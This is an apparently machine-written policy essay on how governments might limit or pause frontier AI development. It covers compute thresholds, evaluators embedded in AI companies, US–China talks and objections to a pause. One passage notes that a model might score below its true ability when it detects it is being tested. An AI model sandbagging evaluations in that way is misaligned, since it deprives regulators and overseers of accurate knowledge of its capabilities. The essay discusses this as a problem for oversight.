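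The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress did, a ban on "super intelligence" without its own definition might cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

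### Measuring progress when algorithms improve

A pause or pace limit needs a measure of progress. SB 53 uses computing power for its threshold, but improving algorithms would quickly weaken such a limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two, so a limit fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer cover it.

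Some frontier models already fall below that limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. Legislators could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually cover universities and small firms.

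A regulator could instead measure what models can do, but the results would come only after training, and a model might score below its true ability if it detected that it was being tested. Limiting the computing power a company can use for research would avoid both problems, though more efficient algorithms would let the company do more with the same amount. Limiting how fast AI improves itself would also require measuring how much of the research AI does. A company could make that share look low by having an employee approve each of the AI's decisions.

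### Checking that companies comply

Amodei proposes to solve the problem of verification by embedding evaluators in AI companies. They would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators at OpenAI all year, rather than only for six days after the July attack, might have learned of the earlier warnings in time to act.

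Evaluators still depend on the company to show them everything. They may also be reluctant to report bad news if the company can choose and dismiss them. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding", recommends outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

Construction is easier to check than research, because an inspector can see whether someone is building a data centre. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building new AI data centres. A draft of their bill published by Sanders's office (2026) cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. But companies could continue to train better models in their existing data centres, and the ban would also affect hospitals or banks that needed more computing for ordinary AI.

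### China and what governments will accept

American officials often reject limits because they fear China would overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he puts Chinese models at 80% or 90% of the power of American ones and complains that they lack guardrails. If he is right about the gap, a long American pause could give up the lead. A lead that small also makes it harder for America to stop superintelligence by itself.

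In September, Bessent discussed rogue AI agents and attacks by non-state groups with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Washington planned a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Yet in the same weeks, Trump said he did not want a safety deal with China.

In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

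On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would by itself stop anyone from building a more capable model.

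So far, governments have been willing to endorse human control as a principle and to exchange warnings. They have not accepted limits on their own companies or foreign inspections of their data centres, and a ban would need both. Warnings could help bring about a ban, since governments that learn of each other's accidents may come to see the danger in the same way, but the autumn's talks provide little evidence that this will happen.

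### Objections to limiting development

Bessent also criticised "alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community", which he said was "not leadership". When his interviewer asked about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." The complaint about solutions is partly fair to Hinton, who admits he doesn't know how to make a superintelligence safe, but less fair to Amodei, who had published a plan three weeks earlier and started on the part his company could do alone. Companies could slow down somewhat without waiting for a law. But an executive who does so alone may hand the lead to a rival, and only the government can waive competition law so that they can all slow down together.

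Delay would also harm people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's pause could mean that people die of diseases AI would have cured. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that researchers could keep using existing models and specialised medical ones. This is a good reply to the extent that those models can find the cures, but nobody knows how far they can. It is a weaker defence of the Sanders–Casar bill, which might also ban the best existing models. A short delay is easier to defend if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

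Limits could also concentrate power. A pause might protect today's leading AI companies from new competitors, and an agreement among them to slow down would resemble a cartel. A government that stopped companies from building superintelligence might secretly keep building it for its own military. Sanders and Casar would apply their ban to every "person or entity", but their summary doesn't mention the armed forces, and governments have exempted their own militaries from other AI laws. Sanders replies that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" already decide the future of AI. An unregulated race may well concentrate power too, if the winner gets a superintelligence. Limits are therefore safest when an independent body enforces them on both companies and governments, but governments are least likely to accept limits of that kind.

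These limits would do almost nothing about present misuse. Criminals would keep the models they already use during a pause. Slower development would delay models that are better at hacking or at helping someone make a virus, which would give defenders more time. A shutdown order could stop a company from running a model that criminals were using, but it could not stop criminals from running copies on their own computers.
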